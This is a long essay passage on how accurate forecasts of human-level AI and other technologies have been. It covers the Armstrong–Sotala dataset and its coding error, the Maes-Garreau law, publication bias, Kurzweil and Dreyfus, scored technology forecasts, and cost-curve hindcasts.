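Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50 percent chance, or the median expert's date for a group. A few people had predicted only a weaker or a stronger kind of AI, and he left their dates unchanged because the two kinds were about equally common.

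Interpreting the predictions took some guesswork. "Within thirty years" might mean a range with a midpoint 15 years away, or a date 30 years away. Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts, later reinterpreted the predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree by 50 years, but that Armstrong's method could put their dates that far apart.

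The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, made by 34 of the 95 predictors, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found that similar shares of the people they classed as experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33) predicted this. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

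### Why expertise might not help

Armstrong and Sotala expected this result before they looked at the data. They drew on work by psychologists, including Daniel Kahneman, on when experts' judgement is good. Experts do well at repetitive tasks that they can break into parts and analyse objectively, and badly at unique tasks, especially those without feedback. Someone who predicted in 1985 that AI would arrive in 2010 had to wait 25 years to find out they were wrong, which left little chance to learn from the mistake. Of the ten task features that Armstrong and Sotala considered, the only one that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that people expect them to make some errors.

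They also distinguish insight from "grind", meaning progress that comes from hard work and money. People can predict grind fairly well. Publishers' release dates for video games, for instance, are often optimistic but seldom absurd. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, even though they know exactly what needs proving. Many of the AI predictions ignored the possible need for new insights by assuming that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second.

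This is a good argument that dating AI is hard, but it doesn't show how badly experts do. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) notes that experts predict some things very well, such as the outcomes of chemical reactions, and that AI Impacts had not investigated how inaccurate a "poor" expert prediction usually is. Armstrong and Sotala also think that forecasters can improve their chances by breaking the problem into parts, building explicit models and making interim predictions that they can check. But a surprisingly large number of the forecasters they studied did none of this, and some relied entirely on their feelings.

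### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. In the columns for how each person had reached their prediction, 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts.

The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons, along with non-experts who relied on expert opinion. Experts who used a model or an argument were therefore counted as non-experts. Five people, including the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, were in both groups. In a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that the error came from a misunderstanding about what his coding of the data meant. He added that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had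 published their data.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions using four groups from AI Impacts. AGI researchers here are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

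The groups do differ, although the samples are small. AI Impacts' version of the data has only 41 predictions from 2000 onwards, six of them from people outside AI and futurism. The correction removes one reason to think that experts have no special knowledge of the date, but it doesn't show that they have any. AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they understand the problem better, or because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it.

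### Always twenty years away

Dates about twenty years ahead are popular regardless of who counts as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala mention the common explanation that such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant but is too far off to be proved wrong during their current career. Another explanation, which doesn't assume self-interest, would be a constant hazard rate, meaning that human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already.

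AI Impacts used an edited version of the dataset to test whether people tend to place AI a fixed number of years ahead. It removed survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that the original search had missed, leaving 65. The correlation between when someone made a prediction and how many years ahead they placed AI was only 0.13. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions. But most of the predictions came from a period of about twenty years, so the dataset is a weak test of whether people's habits change. The six predictors from before 1980 all expected AI sooner than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. AI Impacts concluded that there is weak evidence of a tendency to predict AI in about 20 years, and little evidence that bias causes it.

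The British mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly predicted that advanced AI was roughly two decades away. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, found that in 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain to take about 20 years. In 1962 Good guessed 1978 for a machine intelligent enough to set off an explosion of scientific progress, and in 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

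Only about a third of the 95 predictors chose a date in the most popular ten-year range, so anyone who guessed that range for the next predictor would usually be wrong. If everyone always predicted that human-level AI was about twenty years away, it would be easy to predict their forecasts, but not when they would be right. The most common forecast in 2036, if human-level AI still hadn't arrived, would be for about 2056. Someone who says "twenty years" every year will be right once, twenty years before AI arrives, but nothing about that year's prediction will distinguish it from the others.

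Armstrong and Sotala found that failed AI predictions look much the same as the full set of predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't show that newer forecasters are repeating old mistakes. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two thirds of those from 1990 and one third of those from 2000. Half of the failed predictions were for ten years ahead, compared with a third of all the predictions. So if forecasters' habits haven't changed, failed predictions should have shorter horizons than the full set. Since the two sets look similar, newer forecasters are probably choosing different horizons from older ones. With only 15 failures, though, the similarity may mean very little.

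### The Maes-Garreau law

Another suspicion is that people predict a technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, called this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* recounts a story that Maes collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy. The story is third-hand, and Kelly reports that nobody kept the data.

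Evidence from predictions of human-level AI goes against the Maes-Garreau law, which says that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22 percent) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the law held, older people would expect a much shorter wait because they have fewer years left, but the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

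Wishful thinking could still affect predictions in other ways, for example if people who think AI will be good for the world expect it sooner. The law could also hold for mind uploading, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

### Which dates people publish

Published dates could be too early on average even if every forecaster were unbiased. Someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century, and publishers may find a book predicting the earlier date more exciting.

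The way people collect predictions can add to the problem. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test (converse well enough to be taken for human) by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also included several estimates of 70 years from a group who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The collectors had recorded only the first answer, a method that makes the date depend on the question almost regardless of what the group believes.

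Surveys should suffer less from these effects, since people answer them whether or not they have something exciting to report. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that about half of the surveys gave later dates, while the rest roughly matched the statements. Its very rough estimate is that publication effects make the median date too early by less than a decade. Someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it much sooner, so the dates recorded from public statements may be later than the speakers believe, which would make the gap between statements and surveys look smaller than it is.

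Career choice may bias predictions more, because people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to go into AI research, and those who think general intelligence is within reach are more likely to work on AGI. In predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, treats these gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, because real expertise could explain some or all of them. AI Impacts still expects collections of AI predictions to be too early by something like decades, since AI and AGI researchers make most of the predictions.

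Correcting for all of this by adding twenty years to every forecast would be a mistake, because the estimates overlap, they come from small samples, and no one can check them against the true date. They also apply to collections of opinions, and a forecast derived from an explicit model may have quite different errors.

### Dartmouth, Dreyfus and Kurzweil

Individual cases can show why a prediction went wrong, which a table of dates can't do. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. (They also repeated the finding that experts resemble non-experts, two years before Grace's correction.)

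John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the Dartmouth proposal in 1955. They wanted ten people to spend two months studying how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer. Armstrong and colleagues think this belief was reasonable at the time. The organisers knew computing as well as anyone, had divided the problem sensibly and had often solved hard problems with simple models. Computers could already do mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so it wasn't obvious that understanding English would be so much harder. The organisers badly underestimated the difficulty, but the proposal didn't give a date for human-level AI, so it isn't strictly a failed timeline.

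The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, underestimated what computers would achieve. In a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that AI researchers kept repeating a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He correctly predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, and he understood why computers would struggle with ambiguity and context. But he also suggested that computers might be near their limits, and that nothing could yet be done directly towards building intelligent machines. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues noted that computers could by then beat every human at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

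Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously. He thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading, Dreyfus was largely right about those methods, but readers could not tell from his report how long it would take to find better ones. It was also hard to know in 1965 that he deserved a hearing, because he had no background in AI and was contradicting the people who did.

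Kurzweil's record is more mixed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues split these into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgements, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". The volunteers couldn't classify the rest. An assessment that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct.

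Armstrong and colleagues consider 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they admit this judgement is subjective. They trust Kurzweil's basic model of exponential progress in computing more than they trust Kurzweil himself, whose generous view of his own record suggests that he doesn't learn much from feedback. His success with predictions for 2009 is also limited evidence for his later dates, because someone can be good at predicting what computers will be able to do in ten years without knowing what human-level intelligence requires.

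### Periods of optimism and pessimism

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and came to think that there was one main period of excitement about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973, and that people now exaggerate how extreme it was. His view differs from the common story that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines and failed to deliver them.

Some early predictions were too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for one to beat the reigning champion. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

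Two of the most famous predictions of human-level AI are weaker examples than they look. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain, some kinds of problem solving or dealing with other people face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI in the modern sense. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied having said this, and the article had other serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

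Other scientists were cautious at the time. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, answered one of Minsky's optimistic bets by asking how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Two years later, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". Answers to the first known survey on the question, from 1972, also look less optimistic than the famous quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

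By the mid-1970s, most AI researchers had realised how hard the problem was. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The collection of AI predictions contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, and all three were based on extrapolating computer power rather than on the success of expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of that boom, to warn their colleagues against expecting too much.

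Muehlhauser draws only cautious conclusions from these forecasts, because about 70 percent of those in AI Impacts' collection come from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's contractors may have found these people because they were close to MIRI's social circle, and a search among machine learning researchers might have produced different dates.

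He also asked himself whether he would have believed the early optimists. He thinks he might have if he had spent less than 15 hours looking into AI and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours his views would probably have ended up closer to those of Shannon and Pierce. This guess is hard to check because he already knew how the next fifty years had gone.

### Whether past failures make AI less likely soon

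Past errors by AI forecasters are a reason to discount current predictions only if today's forecasters share whatever made the earlier ones wrong. The similarity between predictions from before and after 2000 is some evidence that they do. But the field changed its expectations after the 1960s, and a forecaster who now extends a measured trend is using a different method from Good, who guessed a date for a kind of machine that nobody had begun to build.

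The number of failures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all of these predictions were about the same event. When 2000 passed without human-level AI, everyone who had predicted it for the twentieth century was wrong at once. Some of the forecasters had also expressed doubt. In 1965 Good called an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 "more probable than not", and a forecast like that can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen.

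The failed predictions were also bound to be too early, because until human-level AI arrives, a predicted date can be shown to be too early but not too late. If it arrives in 2035, predictions of 2080 will have been too late, but in 2026 they can't yet be counted as mistakes. A list of failed predictions made before human-level AI arrives would therefore contain only dates that were too early, even if forecasters were equally likely to err in either direction.

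For the same reason, failed predictions don't show how close human-level AI is now. A prediction of AI by 1978 would have failed whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2090, so its failure doesn't favour either date. The decades without AI do count as evidence under some of the models in the previous section, such as Laplace's rule, but they would count equally if nobody had made any predictions.

Past mistakes can affect how much you trust a new forecast. Suppose you give human-level AI a 20 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and experts then predict that it will. If you think they are three times as likely to predict this when it is true as when it is false, your probability should rise to about 43 percent. If their record convinces you that they would predict it either way, your probability should stay at 20 percent. To go below 20 percent, you would need other evidence that AI is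 further away than you thought.

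## How forecasts of other technologies turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI against the actual arrival date, but the predicted dates for many other technologies have passed. A record of accurate forecasts made decades ahead would be a reason to trust careful AI timelines more. Luke Muehlhauser looked for such a record in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, which covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from them.

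### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet has grown steadily since the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were precise, such as one from 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 book predicted that there would be about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Researchers who tried to check this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

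Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. A high success rate may mean only that the questions were easy. Testing this requires comparing the forecasts with a simple alternative from the same period, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line drawn through past data, but Muehlhauser found that such comparisons were usually unavailable. He also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, because few projects planned to check the results. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known projects ever checked them.

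A better test would ask competing forecasters many precise questions, record their probabilities and wait at least ten years for the answers. In the meantime, several researchers have scored old technology forecasts as written. The success rates they found range from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

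In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, a think tank. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true and 2 meant a good one. About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate.

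The experts gave some of their best grades to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining got some of the worst. Hines, a futurist and former colleague of Albright's, was surprised by the list's low score and graded it himself, but his results were not much different.

Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, so Muehlhauser (2017) inferred rough ones from what they wrote. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. For a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, they would accept even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is 83 percent, so they presumably gave the innovations on the main list a higher probability. If they gave each of those 100 innovations a 90 percent chance, their Brier score was about 0.45, which is worse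 than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. Muehlhauser accepts that the book is unclear about how far it was meant as a forecast, but he still thinks Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright explained that forecasters had a trend to follow in this area, because the cost of these technologies was already falling steadily in 1967 and their capabilities were rising.

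In *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998), the economist John Kay compares the Hudson Institute's forecasts with what happened. He notes that someone who had projected the pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines from 1966 would have expected far more than occurred, but would have underestimated progress in electronics. A visible trend helped forecasters see the direction of change in computing, but in many fields past progress was a poor guide to how fast change would come.

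### Forecasts of when

Kahn and Wiener gave all their innovations the same deadline, so Albright's experts were mostly judging whether something would happen, while an AI timeline has to predict when. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that named a year. It grew out of an analysis of 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. A forecast counted as correct if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 was correct if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

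By this rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer-range ones did. Of nine features that might have affected accuracy, only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate dates. Events predicted by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, though often not at the predicted time.

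Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, later repeated the exercise for Open Philanthropy with forecasts made at least ten years ahead on subjects including population, energy and the economy. Her team extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 (Mullins 2018, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*). They could establish what had happened for only 435, of which 152 (35 percent) succeeded under the same 30 percent rule.

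The success rate was about the same for near and distant forecasts. It was 34 percent for forecasts ten years ahead, 33 percent for 11 to 20 years and 36 percent for more than 20. But the margin of error allowed for a success grew with the horizon, from three years either side of the predicted date at ten years to nine at 30. The steady success rate therefore means that typical errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon.

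Quantitative trend analysis again did better than expert opinion, with 48 percent of its forecasts succeeding compared with 16 percent. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single document, a 1964 RAND report, so the gap may reflect that report more than experts in general. Some of the report's statements were also odd. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service by 1942, and Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading the forecast.

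Mullins found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, and Fye and colleagues found the same. This contradicts the common belief that technology forecasters are always too optimistic. But Mullins measured error as the gap between the predicted date and the date the event occurred. This leaves out forecasts of events that still haven't happened, and those forecasts may turn out to be the most premature.

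Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He was not convinced by the random guesses she used as a baseline, and he objected that she had treated every forecast as a prediction of a date. That makes sense for a forecast of the year a machine will first fly, but it is odd for a forecast of how many women will have jobs in 1990.

### Forecasts of whether

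Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They collected 81 predictions of military technology for 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the predictions using public information. A prediction was fully correct if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its qualifying tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Partly correct predictions could earn partial credit. The average score was 0.76.

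This rule is much easier to satisfy than the one Fye and colleagues used. A system that appeared in 2001 counted the same as one that appeared in 2019, so the score is weak evidence of how well anyone can predict a date. Kott and Perconti also removed the original qualifications, turning "possible, if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, and they didn't count important technologies that the forecasters missed. Some of the predictions on the list contradict each other. One source predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020, while two others expected combat aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft. A reader in 2000 could not have used the average score to decide which to believe.

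Forecasts about information technology were more accurate here too. Predictions about sensing, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious.

In 1981 a small group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin for each prediction would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably knew something, though 18 predictions are too few to show how much.

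| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's innovations, scored by Albright | 33 | Good and timely, in the average opinion of eight experts | About 45% |
| Technology, Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Technology, Fye and colleagues | More than 10 | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Six subjects, Mullins | 10 or more | Within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
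| Military technology, Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | System exists by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health care, described by Kott and Perconti | 30 | Development occurred or not, as predicted | 72% |

### Individual futurists

Scores for individual futurists depend even more on who grades them. Ray Kurzweil concluded that nearly all of his predictions for 2009 had come true, but volunteers recruited by Armstrong and colleagues rated them true in fewer than half of their judgements. The blogger Dan Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. These graders did not all use the same list of predictions, and they may have treated roughly correct claims differently. Luu complains that Kurzweil "rounds up" the facts in his own favour and assumes that any exponential progress must continue. The people Luu found relatively accurate had studied their subjects in detail.

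Futurists may be praised for their accuracy even when nobody has counted how many of their forecasts came true. In 2014, journalists widely described the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's 1964 forecasts for that year as highly accurate. Kott and Perconti point out that these assessments were anecdotal, and they knew of no quantitative one.

### Tetlock's political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems when he studied expert political judgement. He asked experts for probabilities on precise questions with a fixed set of possible answers, so he could compare their forecasts with random guessing. Some questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely, such as whether a country would spend a larger share of its budget on defence over the next ten years, or whether a state would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon within 25 years.

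Tetlock's often-quoted summary is that the experts' accuracy declined towards chance five years out. When Muehlhauser checked the figures for the Open Philanthropy review, he found a smaller decline than he had expected from that description. Most of the forecasts Tetlock called long-term also looked only three to five years ahead, because when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

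Most questions in his later Good Judgment Project closed within six months, but some ran for over a year. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants were on the right side of 50 percent roughly as often as they would have been by chance. The project's superforecasters, people with outstanding records in its tournaments, did substantially better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their skill declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the questions closed too soon to tell.

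How fast accuracy declines also depends on what people are forecasting. Control of a parliament changes hands regularly, so it is very hard to predict two elections ahead, while a stable long-run trend may stay predictable for much longer. A result about elections therefore doesn't show how far ahead anyone can predict a technology.

### Hindcasts of cost curves

The strongest evidence that people can forecast technology comes from forecasts of costs. Researchers can test a forecasting method by hindcasting, which means giving it only the data available in some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened. This avoids waiting decades for results, and it produces thousands of forecasts by a fixed rule that nobody can reinterpret afterwards.

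Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law was the most accurate, slightly ahead of a generalised form of Moore's law. Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft, says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. The generalised Moore's law says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however many units are produced. A law combining the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

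The two laws perform similarly because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a cost that falls with every doubling also falls at regular intervals. It is therefore hard to tell from past data whether costs fall because time passes or because people make more of the product. If production stopped growing, the two laws would give different forecasts.

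*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that in the vast majority of cases, forecasts from the two laws either both overestimated or both underestimated the cost, by similar amounts. So a forecaster who gets the same answer from both has little extra reason to trust it.

Forecast errors grow substantially the further ahead the forecast date is. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two (3 to 12 cents). For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five (0.4 to 11 cents).

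### How the error grows

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this growth. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend μ plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A forecaster estimates the trend as the average change over the last m years and extends it h years ahead.

Two things then go wrong. First, h new shocks accumulate, and their variances add up to hK². Second, the estimated trend is itself slightly wrong. An average of m years has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same mistake in each of the h years, which multiplies the variance by h². The total is

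error variance = K² × (h + h²/m)

With seven years of data, the typical forecast error is about 1.1 times the size of a typical yearly shock at one year ahead, 3.7 times at seven years and 6.5 times at fourteen. Up to seven years ahead, most of the error comes from new shocks, and it grows roughly with the square root of the horizon. Beyond that, the error in the estimated trend contributes more than new shocks do, and the total error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

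Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent changes in cost. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because shocks persist, so a year of unusually slow progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for this, the formula matched the whole distribution of errors well. Using more past data also made the forecasts more accurate, at least up to 16 years of data, the most they could test properly.

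Nobody has shown this kind of calibration for AI timelines. Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 years of prices that solar modules get about 10 percent cheaper each year, and gave a 5 percent chance that a module would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. But the forecast isn't very precise, as their figures imply an 80 percent interval for 2030 of roughly 4 to 56 cents per watt, compared with 82 cents in 2013.

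For a technology like this, a forecaster can also predict when and by how much her forecast will narrow, provided that the trend continues to behave as it has. Suppose she has seven years of data and wants to know the cost 14 years from now. Her typical error is 6.5 units. Seven years later, with 14 years of data and seven years to go, it will be 3.2 units, and a year before the target date it will be about one unit.

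The test may overstate the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They selected the technologies using each one's full history, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their forecasts also became slightly too optimistic at horizons beyond 11 years, although they had few technologies to test at those horizons. But experts did worse on nuclear power than a trend would have done. For several decades, their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

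### From a cost to a date

These hindcasts tested how well people could predict a technology's cost in a given year, whereas an AI timeline predicts the year in which something will reach a given level. Dividing an error in cost by the yearly rate of improvement converts it into an error in time. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. For one that improves by 10 percent a year, their fitted line puts a typical shock at almost 10 percent, or about one year's progress, so the units in the formula are roughly years. A forecaster with seven years of data who expects a technology to reach a known cost in 14 years should therefore expect to be wrong by about six years, or more if shocks persist.

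Farmer and Lafond work through a case of this kind, in which solar modules compete with an imaginary technology that costs a third as much in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. If the trend continues, solar catches up in 2024. But even if the rival's cost stays constant, their formula gives solar a 10 percent chance of being cheaper in 2018, and the chance doesn't reach 90 percent until about 2045. The range of plausible dates therefore covers 27 years, despite 33 years of data and a known target. It extends further after 2024 than before it because the true rate of improvement may be lower than 10 percent a year, and a slow trend takes a long time to close the gap.

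Suppose the forecaster doesn't know the rival's cost. If it is a third of solar's, the trend reaches it in 2024. If it is a tenth, the date is 2036, and if it is a thirtieth, 2047. Better data on solar would not help her choose between these dates. Someone who extends a trend to predict when human-level AI will arrive has the same problem, because they don't know what level the trend must reach.

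A second problem is that a cost curve can't begin until the product exists. Solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958, but the price series that Farmer and Lafond used for their forecast starts around 1980. Nobody could have drawn a cost curve for human hibernation in 1967, because there was no product to price. The hindcasts therefore show that people can predict how quickly an existing product will get cheaper, but none of them tested whether a cost curve can predict when an invention will first work.

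### Which record applies to AI

An AI timeline combines different kinds of forecast. The price of computing is a cost trend, so forecasters can give it a tested margin of error. Widespread use of AI and its effects on employment or growth are social and economic changes, and economic forecasts had the worst record of the six subjects in Mullins's study, with 17 successes out of 91.

The first machine that can do everything a person can do is closer to a dated invention. In the studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues, between 14 and 37 percent of long-range technology forecasts missed by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a 2026 prediction that human-level AI will arrive in 2046, that means arrival between 2040 and 2052. If AI forecasts are about as accurate as those for other technologies, the prediction has a 14 to 37 percent chance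 of being that close. This estimate is only a starting point, since few of those technologies were as ambitious as human-level AI and many of the forecasts were probably less careful than the best AI timelines.

HLMI is also partly a cost threshold, because its definition requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. Once a machine can do a task, the cost might fall along a curve like solar's, and a forecaster could estimate when it will drop below a human wage. Tasks that no machine can do yet have no such curve, and the last of them will determine when HLMI arrives.

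The successful computing forecasts were mostly about the spread and improvement of things that computers could already do, so their good record is only a limited reason to hope that AI's arrival will be easier to date than that of most inventions. Forecasts about machine intelligence were harder to score. The Open Philanthropy review quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that could beat people at chess. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by 1997, so the forecast came true if chess is enough, but it was wrong on a stricter reading.

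## Forecasts of AI progress that have been scored

Old technology forecasts were hard to score because few gave probabilities or defined success. Since 2019, several projects have asked precise questions about AI progress and recorded the forecasts in a form researchers can check fairly. Most of the questions resolved so far were about events six months to three years away, so the results don't directly test anyone's date for human-level AI. But many AI timelines rest on assumptions about the kinds of progress these questions covered.

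### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

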